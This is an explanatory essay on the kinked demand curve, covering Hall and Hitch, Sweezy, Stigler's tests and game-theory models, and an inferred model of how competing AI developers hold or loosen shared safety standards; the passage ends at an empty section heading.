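# Does the kinked demand curve explain why AI developers' safety standards stay at a shared level?

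## How does a kinked demand curve hold a price in place?

The kinked demand curve is a 1939 theory about markets with few sellers. Economists have mostly used it to explain why prices in such markets often stay the same when costs and demand change. Each seller expects rivals to match a price cut but not a price rise. A cut would therefore win few customers and a rise would lose many, so the seller leaves the price alone. A similar asymmetry might hold AI companies' safety standards at a shared level.

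An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. A firm's demand curve shows how many units it can sell at each price. Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If a price rise of 1 per cent reduces the number of units the firm sells by 2 per cent, the elasticity is 2. On a graph with price on the vertical axis, the flatter the curve, the more strongly buyers respond.

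Marginal cost is what one more unit adds to a firm's costs, and marginal revenue is what it adds to the firm's revenue. Marginal revenue is normally lower than the price, because a firm that wants to sell one more unit has to lower the price on every unit. A profit-maximizing firm increases output until marginal revenue falls to marginal cost.

This rule is hard to apply in an oligopoly because a firm has no single demand curve. A firm that charges 10 and is considering 9 cannot predict its sales at 9 without knowing whether its rivals will also charge 9.

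### Two papers from 1939

As demand fell in the 1930s, prices moved freely where sellers were numerous but hardly at all in concentrated industries, and economists wanted to know why (Heflebower 1955, *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*). Robert Hall and Charles Hitch of Oxford published "Price Theory and Business Behaviour" in May 1939, and Paul Sweezy of Harvard published "Demand under Conditions of Oligopoly" that August. Hall and Hitch arrived at the kinked curve independently of Sweezy (Sen 2004). The economist Richard Kahn may have drawn the curve before the Oxford group began its work, and Heller (1998) discusses his claim in *Richard Kahn's short-term economics and the beginnings of oligopoly theory*.

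Sweezy was partly interested in wages. If a firm's costs can rise without moving its price, then a wage increase comes out of profits and need not feed inflation. Sweezy remarked only at the end of the article that the analysis could throw light on "the much debated problem of rigid prices", and he did not pursue it there. Bradfield (2007), in *The Kinked Demand Curve with a Conjectural Hitch*, concludes from this that rigid prices were never the main point, and that textbooks took that reading from a later critic, George Stigler. This seems half right, because a price that stays the same after a wage increase is a rigid price, even if Sweezy had other uses for the analysis.

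Hall and Hitch arrived at the curve by asking 38 businessmen how they set prices. Of these, 33 were manufacturers, three were retailers and two were builders. Hall and Hitch acknowledged that the sample was small and that they had reached the firms through personal introductions, and they suspected that the people they met were more capable than average. Heflebower adds that 13 of the 38 were in industries with many sellers, where a theory about a few rivals watching each other hardly applies.

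The businessmen's answers did not match the textbook. Hall and Hitch wrote that most were "vague about anything so precise as elasticity" (quoted in the blog post *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price*, 2013), and many made no effort to estimate marginal cost. They used a rule of thumb that Hall and Hitch named "full cost". The firm takes the direct cost of a unit (mainly materials and labour), adds a percentage to cover overheads, and adds a customary profit margin, often 10 per cent. With direct costs of 3 a unit, overheads of about 6.10 and a 10 per cent margin, the price is about 10.

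The numbers come from Miyasaka's (宮坂) Japanese translation of the article, in *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*, a study of the full-cost principle. Thirty of the 38 firms held to full cost. Twelve did so strictly, 15 did so in normal times, and three, all in textiles, did so in principle but not through a long depression. Of the other eight, four deliberately cut prices in bad times because they thought buyers would respond, and one behaved more or less as described in textbooks.

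Firms beyond interwar Britain have also set prices this way. Altomonte and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 14,000 European firms, and roughly 75 per cent of those that set their own prices reported adding a markup to total costs. This supports Hall and Hitch's account of how firms arrive at a price, but it is not evidence about whether rivals would ignore a price rise.

Full cost sets the price level, though less precisely than the formula suggests, and the kink is supposed to explain why no firm moves away from it. In a passage that Heflebower quotes, Hall and Hitch thought the level depended on "historical accidents", such as how large and efficient the firms were when the price settled, and how much they feared newcomers. The kink doesn't explain why the price is 10, and in an industry with a different history the same reasoning could hold it at 12.

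Some of the businessmen kept their prices where they were for the reasons the theory requires, which are that competitors would follow a cut but would follow a rise only partly or not at all. But eight had something close to a moral objection to selling below cost. Others mentioned agreements with competitors, a trade association's minimum prices, buyers who had got used to a certain price, or the nuisance of changing a price list. Several of these reasons would keep a price steady without a kink, so a steady price is weak evidence for the theory. Rivals' reactions to price changes distinguish the theory from the other explanations.

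### The mechanism

Suppose a firm sells 100 units at a price of 10, and its rivals also charge 10. Two demand curves pass through that point, and they differ only in how the rivals respond when the firm changes its price.

Suppose the firm's rivals hold their prices whatever it does. If the firm raises its price, some customers buy less and others switch to a rival that is now cheaper. If it cuts its price, it draws customers from all its rivals. Sales respond strongly in both directions, so this demand curve is flat. Bradfield calls it the *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") curve.

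Now suppose that the rivals copy every price change. Customers gain nothing by switching, so the firm's sales change only if customers buy more or less from the industry as a whole, and they usually do so only slightly. The resulting demand curve is steep and is called the *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") curve.

The theory joins half of each curve. *The Kinked Demand Curve* (Bhaskar, 2007) states the assumption that a firm believes its rivals will match a price cut but not a price rise. This belief is plausible because a rival loses customers if it ignores a cut and gains them if it ignores a rise. The firm therefore faces the flat curve above the going price and the steep curve below it. The two curves meet at the going price in a kink, where the slope changes abruptly.

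At every price other than 10, the firm ends up on the less favourable of the two curves. If it raises its price, it would keep most of its customers if rivals raised theirs too, but they don't. A price cut would win it many new customers if rivals left their prices unchanged, but they match the cut.

### A worked example

Let the flat curve, which applies above the going price, be

P = 15 − 0.05Q

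and let the steep curve, which applies below it, be

P = 18 − 0.08Q

where P is the price and Q the number of units the firm sells. Put Q = 100 into either and the price is 10, so this is where they cross. The elasticity at that point is 2 on the flat curve and 1.25 on the steep one.

Revenue is price times quantity. On the flat curve, revenue is 15Q − 0.05Q², and marginal revenue, the rate at which revenue grows with output, is 15 − 0.10Q. At 100 units it equals 5. On the steep curve, revenue is 18Q − 0.08Q² and marginal revenue is 18 − 0.16Q, which equals 2 at 100 units. As the firm's output passes 100, marginal revenue drops straight from 5 to 2.

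The same is true of single units. The firm can sell 99 units at 10.05 each and take in 994.95, or sell 100 at 10 and take in 1,000, so the hundredth unit adds 5.05 to revenue. To sell 101, it must cut its price to 9.92, because its rivals cut theirs too. It then takes in 1,001.92, so the extra unit adds 1.92.

If each unit costs 3 to make, whatever the output, the hundredth unit adds more than 3 to revenue and the hundred-and-first adds less, so the firm stops at 100 units and charges 10. The table shows its profit, before overheads, at three prices.

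| Price | Profit if rivals hold their prices | Profit if rivals make the same move |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | 720 | 675 |
| 10.00 | 700 | 700 |
| 10.50 | 675 | 703 |

Cutting the price to 9 would raise the firm's profit to 720 if rivals didn't match the cut, and raising the price to 10.50 would increase profit slightly, to 703, if they matched the increase. But the firm expects rivals to match a cut and not an increase. Either change would then reduce its profit to 675, so it keeps its price at 10.

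The same argument works for any marginal cost between 2 and 5. If marginal cost rises from 3 to 4.50, the firm earns less, but 10 is still its best price. A change large enough to take marginal cost outside that range does move the price. At a marginal cost of 6, the firm's best price is 10.50, at which it sells 90 units, even though its rivals stay at 10. At a marginal cost of 1, its best price is 9.50, even though its rivals match the cut.

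The width of the gap limits how far marginal cost can move without changing the price. It equals the quantity sold times the difference between the two slopes, here 100 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 3. If rivals matched cuts only in part, the lower curve would be less steep. With a slope of 0.065, the gap would shrink to 1.5, and a marginal cost below 3.5 would be enough to set off a price cut. If customers were slow to leave after a price rise, the upper curve would be steeper, which would lower the top of the gap. If the two slopes were equal, there would be no gap, and the firm would adjust its price to every change in marginal cost. A kink therefore requires both customers who switch readily and rivals who treat cuts and rises differently, and the gap widens with the degree of each.

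Changes in demand can also leave the price unchanged. Bradfield considers a recession in which customers want half as much at every price. In the example, the two curves then cross at 50 units, still at a price of 10, and marginal revenue still drops from 5 to 2, so the firm sells half as much at the same price. Hall and Hitch likewise said of their own diagram that demand can shift a good way to the left or right without giving anyone a reason to change the price, as long as the kink stays at the same height.

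### What shifts the kink

The kinked demand curve represents a firm's belief about how its rivals would respond to a price change, so nobody can observe it in sales figures while every price stays the same. The theory demands less of firms than the algebra suggests, because businessmen who could not have named an elasticity could still be quite sure that competitors would match a price cut but not a price increase. Because the kink depends on expectations, it can also move or vanish as soon as they change.

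If only one firm's costs rise, its rivals have no reason to match a price increase. But if wages or material costs rise across the industry, each firm can guess that the others would like to charge more too. Hall and Hitch expected prices to move in such cases, because every firm would recalculate its full cost and reach a similar answer. This is hard to reconcile with Sweezy's hope that a wage increase would leave prices unchanged, at least when the increase is general. It also makes prices harder to interpret, because firms that change prices together after a common shock may be responding only to the shock and not to each other.

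Bradfield extends this with what he calls the conjectural hitch. In a recession, when every firm is losing money and knows that the others are too, a firm may decide that its rivals would welcome a price rise and follow it. If it is right, the kink moves to a higher price. In the example above, a firm that believed this would use the 703 in the table instead of the 675, and raise its price to 10.50. According to Bradfield, both of the 1939 papers also allowed for a reversed kink. In a boom, firms might follow a rise but ignore a cut, because they are already at full capacity and couldn't serve more customers. He finds little evidence that this happens.

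The interviews gave some support to the idea that firms were more willing to cut prices in a depression than to raise them when demand was high. Of the 18 firms that charged full cost normally or in principle, 12 told Hall and Hitch that they would charge less if trade became very depressed. Only two of all 30 full-cost firms would charge more when they had more orders than they could fill. Hall and Hitch also described how a stable price breaks down when one firm cuts out of panic or foolishness and the rest have to follow. A kink discourages that first cut but doesn't make it impossible.

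The kink also depends on rivals knowing about a price cut and matching it quickly. Sweezy saw that a firm might get around the kink by giving customers a secret discount. While the discount stays secret, the firm is on the flat demand curve below the going price, where a cut is profitable. Bradfield doubts that the secret lasts long, since rivals notice that they are losing customers and work out why. Bhaskar points out that the theory assumes that whatever a firm earns before its rivals respond to its cut is too little to matter. If rivals need a year to respond, a cut could be well worth making.

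### From prices to safety standards

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are also few, and each watches what the others release. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each must decide how much precaution to apply to its models, and that level is its safety standard. Three parts of the standard matter most here.

Refusal strictness is how readily a model declines requests that might lead to harm. A strict model refuses more dangerous requests, and usually some harmless ones that resemble them. Evaluation time is how long the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it. Red-teaming means attacking one's own model before release to find out how someone could get it to cause harm, so that the developer can fix the weakness.

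All of these can leave users worse off. A user whose harmless question is refused gets less for the same subscription price. A customer waiting for a model still in testing has to use an older one or a competitor's new one. Red-teaming doesn't harm users directly, but it takes time, and the fixes that follow may make the model more cautious. A stricter model might therefore affect users much as a price increase would, and a laxer model as a price cut would.

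If so, the 1939 argument carries over, with tightening (raising a safety standard) in place of a price rise and loosening (lowering it) in place of a price cut. No published work seems to have applied the kinked demand curve to AI safety this way, so what follows is an inference from the price theory, not a finding. A developer that tightens alone would lose users to rivals that don't, while one that loosens first would gain little because its rivals would soon loosen too. Each developer would then keep to the shared standard, even if its own view of the danger had shifted somewhat or the standard had come about by accident.

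## Has the theory held up for prices?

The kinked demand curve has done badly as an explanation of rigid prices, but rather better as a description of how firms expect their rivals to behave. Most of the tests concern rigidity, probably because records of past prices are easier to find than records of what firms expected.

### Stigler's test

George Stigler published the best-known test of the theory in 1947, in *The Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve and Rigid Prices*. According to Smith's *Note on the Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve* (1948), the test had two parts. Stigler studied the price histories of firms in certain oligopolies to see whether businessmen had good reason to expect rivals to follow price cuts but not price rises. He also measured how flexible prices were in 19 concentrated industries.

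Bhaskar notes that the price histories did not show the asymmetry the theory predicts. This would be strong evidence against the kink if firms raised prices at random. But a firm that believes in the kink raises its price only when it has reason to think rivals will follow, for instance when wages have gone up for everyone. Price rises that rivals would not have followed are therefore mostly missing from the record.

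The second part of the test compared oligopolies with monopolies. A monopolist has no rivals and therefore no kink of this kind, so if kinks make prices sticky, monopoly prices should change more often. Stigler found the opposite. *The Relative Rigidity of Monopoly Pricing* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) gives his counts, which come from US government bulletins for June 1929 to May 1937. Nickel and aluminium were monopolies. The price of nickel never changed, and the price of aluminium changed twice. Of the 19 oligopoly products, only sulphur had fewer than four price changes, and half had more than ten.

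Two monopolies make a small comparison group. The bulletins also gave a price index for each industry rather than each firm's own price, and an index can move when only one of several sellers changes its price. Julian Simon avoided this problem in 1969 by using the advertising rates of individual business magazines from 1955 to 1964. The more competitors a magazine had, the more often its rates changed.

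Walter Primeaux and Mark Bomball published a cleaner test in 1974, comparing 17 electricity duopolies (markets with two suppliers) with 22 monopolies from 1959 to 1970. Electricity is the same whoever sells it, and secret discounts could not distort the comparison because the law forbade utilities to depart from their printed rates. Each duopolist changed its prices more often than a comparable monopolist. The duopolists changed prices two or three times as often for customers who used little power, and roughly one and a half times as often for heavy users.

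The one study that did not repeat Stigler's result was by Primeaux and Mickey Smith, who looked at 88 major drugs between 1963 and 1973. They could not reject the hypothesis that monopolists and oligopolists changed their prices equally often. Rotemberg and Saloner suspect this is because most of the monopoly drugs were about to lose their patents, and their makers may have been adjusting prices in anticipation of competition. Even if both groups did change prices equally often, that would not support a theory meant to explain why oligopoly prices are unusually rigid.

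### Why monopoly prices change so rarely

Rotemberg and Saloner's explanation weakens the test, though they were not trying to defend the kink. They assume that changing a price has drawbacks, such as the expense of new price lists or the annoyance to customers, and they ask who has more to gain from changing it anyway.

Suppose buyers want 10 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 4 to make. A monopolist's best price is 7, at which it sells 3 units. If the unit cost rises to 5, its best price becomes 7.50, but it earns only slightly more by changing its price (6.25) than by staying at 7 (6). Now suppose two identical firms share the same market and compete so hard that both charge 4, their unit cost, and sell 3 units each. If the unit cost rises to 5 and neither firm changes its price, each loses 3. A firm that raises its price to 5 avoids that loss, even if all its customers leave.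 So if changing a price costs 1, both competitors will raise their prices, while the monopolist will stay at 7.

Rotemberg and Saloner get the same result when the two products differ, as long as buyers see them as close enough substitutes. Competitors thus have a reason unrelated to kinks to change prices often, and those changes could easily hide a kink in Stigler's data. The tests do rule out a kink strong enough to make oligopoly prices stickier than monopoly prices. Many economists had taken the theory to imply this greater stickiness.

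Bradfield goes further and calls Stigler's test inappropriate, since both of the 1939 articles also discussed unstable prices. Primeaux had co-written two of the unfavourable studies, but in *A More General-Theory of Kinked Demand Curve*, Awh and Primeaux (1992) argue that economists had so far rejected the theory on "theoretically unacceptable grounds". They revived a broader version by the economist Efroymson, which they say every earlier test had overlooked. Efroymson had written about both the ordinary kink and the reversed one, though Bradfield reports that he had lost enthusiasm for the reversed kink by 1955. *The Kinked Demand Curve – The Demand for Labour* also judges the earlier tests invalid, and concludes that firms in the motor car industry behaved as though they faced a kink.

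People kept using the curve after Stigler's article. In a 1978 article that Bradfield quotes, Stigler counted 189 references to the kink, of which 143 were favourable, 29 neutral and 17 unfavourable. Diamond (2005), in *Measurement, incentives and constraints in Stigler's economics of science*, reads the 1978 article as Stigler's evidence that economics does not always progress. Bradfield reads the same count as a sign that textbooks neglect a good theory. We can't use the count to choose between these readings, because it measures how popular the curve was, not whether firms face one.

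### Asking firms what they expect

The kink comes from what a firm believes its rivals will do, so the most direct test is to ask firms what they believe. Bhaskar, Machin and Reid (1991), in *Testing a Model of the Kinked Demand Curve*, analysed a survey that asked firms how they expected competitors to respond to a price rise or a price cut. Firms expected different responses to rises and cuts, which the three researchers took as some support for modified versions of the theory. The size of the difference varied with the business cycle and certain characteristics of the firm.

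This is better evidence for the kink than steady prices would be. It also fits the suggestion in the 1939 papers that booms and slumps change what firms expect of each other. However, a survey of expectations can't show whether rivals would behave that way. A firm that expects an asymmetric response may also still change its price often if its costs move enough, so the survey and Stigler's counts can both be right.

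### Gaps in the argument

The oldest complaint about the theory is that it explains why a price stays where it is but not how it got there. In the worked example with a unit cost of 3, any common starting price between about 8.77 and 10.50 would hold as 10 does, provided the slopes of the two demand curves stay the same. Bradfield quotes the economist Robert Rothschild, who in 1992 called the location of the kink "indeterminate and hence unpredictable". Hall and Hitch needed their full-cost rule to explain how firms arrived at the price.

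Stigler also objected that the theory doesn't explain how a new kink forms after the price changes. When the firm's unit cost rises to 6, it moves to 10.50 while its rivals stay at 10. It isn't clear whether the firm should now expect its rivals to come up to 10.50 or the kink to remain at 10. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot suggested in 1971 that firms raise their prices gradually until rivals stop following. This is a sensible way to find a kink, but it doesn't explain why the kink exists.

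Bhaskar raises a more awkward problem. The theory assumes that profits made before rivals respond are too small to matter, so a trial price rise costs nothing. A firm can raise its price from 10 to 10.50 and wait. If its rivals follow, each firm earns 703 instead of 700, and if they don't, it goes back to 10. The rivals know it will go back unless they follow, and they too would rather earn 703, so they should follow. On this argument, the price should rise to 10.50, where joint profit is highest, and a kink below that level should not last.

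### Replies from game theory

From the 1980s, economists rebuilt the kinked demand curve using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They specified when each firm moves and how it can respond, then looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no firm can do better by changing only its own.

Bhaskar published one such model in 1988, and Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite had published a similar one in 1986. In both, firms settle their prices before any sales take place. Bhaskar later set out a simple variant of the Kalai and Satterthwaite model with two stages. In the first, each firm names a price. In the second, each may lower its price, but not below the lowest price named in the first stage. Suppose three firms have unit costs of 2, 3 and 4, and buyers want 18 − P units at a price of P and go to the cheapest firm. If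 all three firms had to charge the same price, they would prefer 10, 10.50 and 11 respectively. Each can safely name the price it prefers, because the price it names affects the common price only if it is the lowest. The three therefore name 10, 10.50 and 11, and the two higher-cost firms then lower their prices to 10 to keep their customers.

Those two firms face a kink at 10, because the other firms would match a price cut but not a price increase. In the model, the kink is at the price the lowest-cost firm prefers. If that firm's unit cost rises from 2 to 2.50, the common price rises to 10.25. So the price isn't rigid, although modest changes in the other two firms' costs don't change it.

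The floor on second-stage prices is artificial, and Bhaskar's 1988 model has no such floor. In that model, two firms can keep lowering their prices until neither wants to go further. A firm gains nothing by undercutting, because the other can always lower its own price in response before sales begin.

In Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), sales continue while two firms selling the same product respond to each other's prices. All buyers go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The firms take turns setting prices, and each must keep its price for two periods. When a firm moves, it responds only to its rival's current price, so its strategy is a list of replies, one for each price the rival might have set.

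Their example has seven possible prices, numbered here from 0 to 6, and production costs nothing. The table shows the industry's profit at each price and the replies in two equilibria.

| Rival's current price | Industry profit per period at that price | Reply in the kinked equilibrium | Reply in the price-war cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
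| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 or 3, at random | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 or 5, at random |

In the kinked equilibrium, both firms charge 3 and earn 4.5 each per period. If one firm raises its price to 4, the other stays at 3 and takes all the customers, so the first earns nothing until it can change its price two periods later. If it cuts to 2, it earns 8 that period. Its rival then cuts to 1, so the firm earns nothing in the second period. In the third, it can do no better than return to 3, where it still earns nothing because its rival is at 1. The rival then returns to 3 as well. Over the three periods the firm has earned 8 instead of 13.5, so a patient firm doesn't cut.

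The rival responds to a price cut by going lower still, whereas in the 1939 theory it only matches the cut. Once the price reaches 1, each firm would like the other to raise its price first. Each therefore chooses at random whether to stay at 1 or go back up, and very patient firms would stay about 43 per cent of the time. A price war has to reduce profits enough to deter the first cut, but not so much that the rival would refuse to fight it.

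In the other equilibrium the price never settles. When one firm charges 5, the other charges 4, the first cuts to 3, and so on down to 0, where neither earns anything. Eventually one of them raises its price back to 5 and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described such price wars in the 1920s. Each firm undercuts because it correctly expects its rival to undercut anyway, a mistrust that Maskin and Tirole call "self-justifying".

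Demand, costs and the firms' patience are the same in both cases, so an economist who knew all three still couldn't say whether the price would stay at 3 or keep cycling. That depends on what the firms expect of each other, which seriously limits the theory's use for prediction.

Maskin and Tirole also work out which prices a kink can hold when firms are patient and can choose from many closely spaced prices. A price below the monopoly level (the one that maximizes industry profit) must yield at least four-sevenths of monopoly profit, and a price above it at least two-thirds. The two-thirds limit comes from a firm's option to undercut to the monopoly price. The firm would take the whole monopoly profit for one period and, at worst, earn nothing for the next two before the old price returned. If it didn't undercut, it would earn half the current industry profit in each of those three periods,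 so undercutting is profitable unless one and a half times the current industry profit is at least the monopoly profit. In the example, the two limits allow any price from just above 1 to about 4.7.

The lower limit comes from something like Bhaskar's objection. Trying a price rise is costly in this model because the firm can't immediately reverse it when customers leave. But if the going price is very low, a firm can gain by raising its price far enough that the market takes several moves to come back down. The objection therefore rules out the lowest prices but doesn't force firms all the way up to the monopoly price.

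The range shrinks to a single price if firms can renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole point out that after a cut the two firms might "talk things over" and agree to skip the price war, so the threat of war would no longer deter cuts. If the firms' strategies must survive renegotiation, and both firms use the same strategy, the only equilibrium left is a kink at the monopoly price. This kink moves when demand changes. If the monopoly price falls, the firms cut straight to the new one. If it rises a lot, they go straight up to it, but if it rises only a little, they first fight a price war over the larger market. Maskin and Tirole expect prices in general to fall quickly and rise slowly, because the first firm to raise its price loses customers until the other follows.

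Prices can still be rigid in Maskin and Tirole's model if firms don't renegotiate. In the example, costs could fall enough to make 2 the best price, but the firms might stay at 3 for fear of starting a price war. Maskin and Tirole admit, however, that they have no theoretical reason to expect firms to choose that equilibrium. Bhaskar concludes that none of the modern versions is a theory of price rigidity. He considers them models of collusion, in which each firm avoids undercutting because it knows its rivals can respond.

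### Kinks that come from customers

A firm can also face a kink when its rivals don't react. Suppose a shop sells one unit each to 100 regular customers at a price of 10, and each unit costs it 3. Its customers see its price every time they visit, but they learn other shops' prices only if they go and look. If the shop raises its price to 10.50, all its customers notice, and perhaps 10 leave. If it cuts its price to 9.50, most customers of other shops don't hear about it, so perhaps only two switch. Profit falls from 700 to 675 after the rise and to 663 after the cut. If the cut had attracted 10 customers, profit would have risen to 715.

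Loss aversion can have a similar effect. People who are loss averse mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. If buyers think of 10 as the normal price, paying 10.50 feels like a loss, and raising the price to that level drives away more buyers than cutting it to 9.50 would attract. *The Impact of Consumer Loss Aversion on Pricing* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2004) examines this subject. Some of Hall and Hitch's businessmen may have had something like loss aversion in mind when they said that buyers had got used to a certain price.

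Loss aversion also complicates Stigler's comparison, because a monopolist's customers can be loss averse too. If both monopolists and oligopolists face this kind of kink, we can't tell whether it exists by comparing their prices.

Inattentive customers don't always keep prices fixed, though. Ray, Chen and colleagues studied wholesale prices, where the customers are retailers. Retailers who find it costly to change their own prices ignore small changes in what they pay. A manufacturer can then raise its price slightly without losing sales, but a slight cut doesn't increase sales, so small increases become more common than small cuts. Retailers find large changes worth responding to in either direction, so the asymmetry disappears for those changes.

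Secret discounts distinguish the two sources of a kink quite well. A firm that keeps its price unchanged because it fears its rivals' reaction can offer a discount secretly, as Sweezy recognized. Secrecy doesn't help if the firm is holding its price because outsiders wouldn't notice a cut. It should then advertise the cut, but advertising also informs its rivals. A firm with both problems has no easy way to profit from a cut.

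The two kinds of kink also call for different evidence. A researcher can test whether rivals create a kink by asking firms what they expect, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, or by looking at what rivals did after one firm changed its price alone. A kink that comes from customers should show up in purchase records, such as the checkout data that Dossche, Heylen and Van den Poel (2010) used in *The Kinked Demand Curve and Price Rigidity*. The same distinction applies to AI developers. If users leave a model that has become stricter, that isn't evidence about whether other developers would match a looser one. And even if no other developer would match it, loosening could still fail to benefit the developer if few users of other models noticed.

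## What changes when a firm chooses safety instead of price?

Rivals' reactions can hold a safety standard in place much as they hold a price, but less reliably. If rivals match a firm's price cut, the firm earns less from every customer it already had. But a developer still collects the same subscription revenue after rivals match its lower safety standard, and it spends less on safety. A developer that sees little danger to itself from a less safe model may therefore lower its standard even when it is sure that every rival will follow.

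Economists have seldom applied the kink to anything but prices. *Advertised and Instore Specials* applies it to supermarkets' special offers, which are still prices. Economics Online's *Kinked Demand Curve* gives the textbook account, in which firms turn to advertising and branding because their prices are rigid. If so, a kink in price could make firms compete harder on everything else, and for an AI developer that includes how permissive its model is. *Kinked Norms of Behaviour and Cooperation* (Currarini and Marini, 2011) is the closest to a safety version. It extends the kink to a wide class of choices, including contributions to a public good, but doesn't discuss safety standards or AI.

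### One more point of strictness

The model below is an inference from the price theory, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that strictness comes in points, and that a developer is deciding whether to add one, remove one or do nothing. Its price stays the same. The decision depends on five quantities:

- *m* is the monthly profit from one customer.
- *a* is the number of customers the developer loses if it adds a point and its rivals don't.
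- *b* is the number it loses if all developers add a point together.
- *c* is the direct monthly cost of the point, such as staff and computing time for testing.
- *H* is the own harm cost that the point avoids. This is the expected monthly cost to the developer itself from liability, lost trust or new regulation.

The customers in *b* give up on AI models of this kind altogether, while *a* also includes those who switch to a rival. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) makes the standard assumptions that a firm loses customers when a rival improves its product, and that the firm's own quality affects its sales more than the quality of all its rivals together. If users experience strictness as lower quality, these assumptions imply that *a* is larger than *b* and that *b* is larger than zero.

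Only customers who are close to leaving count towards *a* and *b*. Gaudin credits this point to work on monopoly by Spence and Sheshinski in the 1970s. A monopolist chooses quality based on its value to people who are undecided about buying, not to those who would buy anyway. Similarly, a developer's calculation includes ten users who cancel over refusals but not a thousand who complain and keep paying.

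Now let *p* be the share of a tightening that rivals match, and *u* the share of a loosening that they match. If rivals add 0.6 of a point on average when the developer adds one, *p* is 0.6. The developer then loses (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* customers by tightening, so tightening pays if

H > m[(1 − p)a + pb] + c

Assume that removing a point has the same effects in reverse. The developer gains customers and saves the direct cost, but bears more harm. Loosening pays if

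H < m[(1 − u)a + ub] + c

If *H* lies between these two limits, neither move pays and the standard stays where it is. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of this band:

m(u − p)(a − b)

As with prices, the band disappears if rivals match both kinds of move equally, or if no customers switch between developers.

### A worked example

Suppose each customer brings in a profit of $10 a month. The developer would lose 600,000 customers if it added a point alone, and 100,000 if everyone else added one too. In millions of dollars a month, *ma* is 6 and *mb* is 1. Let the direct cost *c* be 2.

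If rivals match every loosening and no tightening (*u* = 1, *p* = 0), a firm gains by tightening when *H* is above 6 + 2 = 8 and by loosening when *H* is below 1 + 2 = 3. It keeps its standard unchanged for any *H* from 3 to 8. If rivals match 80 per cent of a loosening and 60 per cent of a tightening, that range shrinks to between 4 and 5.

The table shows what the developer would gain or lose each month, in millions of dollars, by moving one point.

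| Own harm cost (H) | Tighten, full asymmetry | Loosen, full asymmetry | Tighten, partial asymmetry | Loosen, partial asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | +2 | −4 | +3 |
| 4.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | +2 | −7 | +5 | −6 |

At an *H* of 10, the developer tightens its safety standard even if none of its rivals follow. At 4.5, it leaves the standard unchanged. At 1, it loosens the standard, although it expects every rival to do the same.

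Within the band, the developer can also change its estimate of *H* without changing its standard. Under full asymmetry, new evidence could persuade it that *H* is 7 instead of 4, and it still wouldn't tighten alone. The standard can also stay the same when the direct cost of safety changes. If *H* is 4.5 and that cost rises from 2 to 3, the band moves up to between 4 and 9, which still includes *H*. The developer loosens only once the direct cost passes 3.5, or 2.5 under partial asymmetry.

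A developer inside the band would prefer a stricter standard if everyone adopted it. When all developers add a point, each loses only the customers in *b*, so at an *H* of 4.5 each gains 4.5 − 1 − 2 = 1.5. A developer might therefore lobby for a rule requiring a precaution it refuses to take alone. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model that similarly implies firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the example, a developer would support a rule adding one point for everyone if its *H* were above 3 and oppose it if its *H* were below 3.

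### Why a matched loosening can still pay

In the earlier price example, a firm that cuts its price from 10 to 9 loses 1 on each of the 100 units it already sells, or 100 in total. If its rivals match the cut, it sells only 12.5 more units at a profit of 6 each, which adds 75. The main deterrent is the revenue the firm would lose on customers who were already buying.

A developer that loosens its safety standard gives up no such money. If the developer with an *H* of 1 removes a point and all its rivals do the same, its existing customers keep paying the same subscription. It gains 1 from people who now find the product worth having, saves 2 in direct costs and bears 1 in extra harm. It is 2 better off, and so is every rival in the same position. If the rivals had not followed, it would have been 7 better off. Matching by rivals therefore removes most of the gain from loosening, whereas it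 turns the gain from a price cut into a loss.

The developers can then remove another point, for the same reason. If *H* is small, the model therefore predicts that standards will fall together and no developer will regret moving first. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that AI companies were loosening guardrails in the race to be first. A low *H* would move standards in that direction, although companies that loosen at the same time need not be matching each other. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) traces a race to the bottom to first-mover advantages instead.

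How far developers loosen their standards depends on whether *H* rises as they do. It probably does, since the first few precautions are likely to prevent the worst and most obvious harms. Suppose *H* is 12 minus the current standard. Under full asymmetry, developers that start at 11 loosen to 9, where *H* is 3, and developers that start at 2 tighten to 4, where *H* is 8. Any shared standard from 4 to 9 stays where it is, so the industry's final standard depends on where it started.

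Expecting rivals to match a loosening helps safety here. If developers expected no reaction, they would loosen their standards to 4, each hoping to take customers from the others. They stop at 9 because they don't expect to gain customers if rivals match them.

The developers would also choose a standard of 9 if they decided together and cared only about their joint profit. Currarini and Marini prove that such a joint optimum is stable when everyone expects kinked responses, assuming that the players are alike and that each benefits when the others choose a higher level. With kinked responses, a player who deviates from the optimum does no better than if all the others had copied the move exactly. If they had copied it, everyone would receive the same payoff, which can't be higher than at the optimum. If players expect the others to copy every move, up or down, the joint optimum becomes the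 only stable outcome. In the safety example, *p* and *u* would then both be 1, and the standard would move to 9 from any starting point.

When firms choose prices, this result hurts customers, because the joint optimum is the monopoly price. For safety, the joint optimum is the strictest standard that can last without outside pressure. That standard may still be much too lax for the public, since *H* counts only harm to the developer. A danger that gives a developer an *H* of 1 could do a hundred times as much harm to other people.

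Currarini and Marini also give an example in which worse outcomes are stable, including some where two players choose different levels. If a cautious AI developer and a lax one each expect the other to match any loosening of safety standards and ignore any tightening, both may similarly keep their different standards. The kink is therefore a better explanation of why standards don't change than of why they are equal.

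### Would rivals really match?

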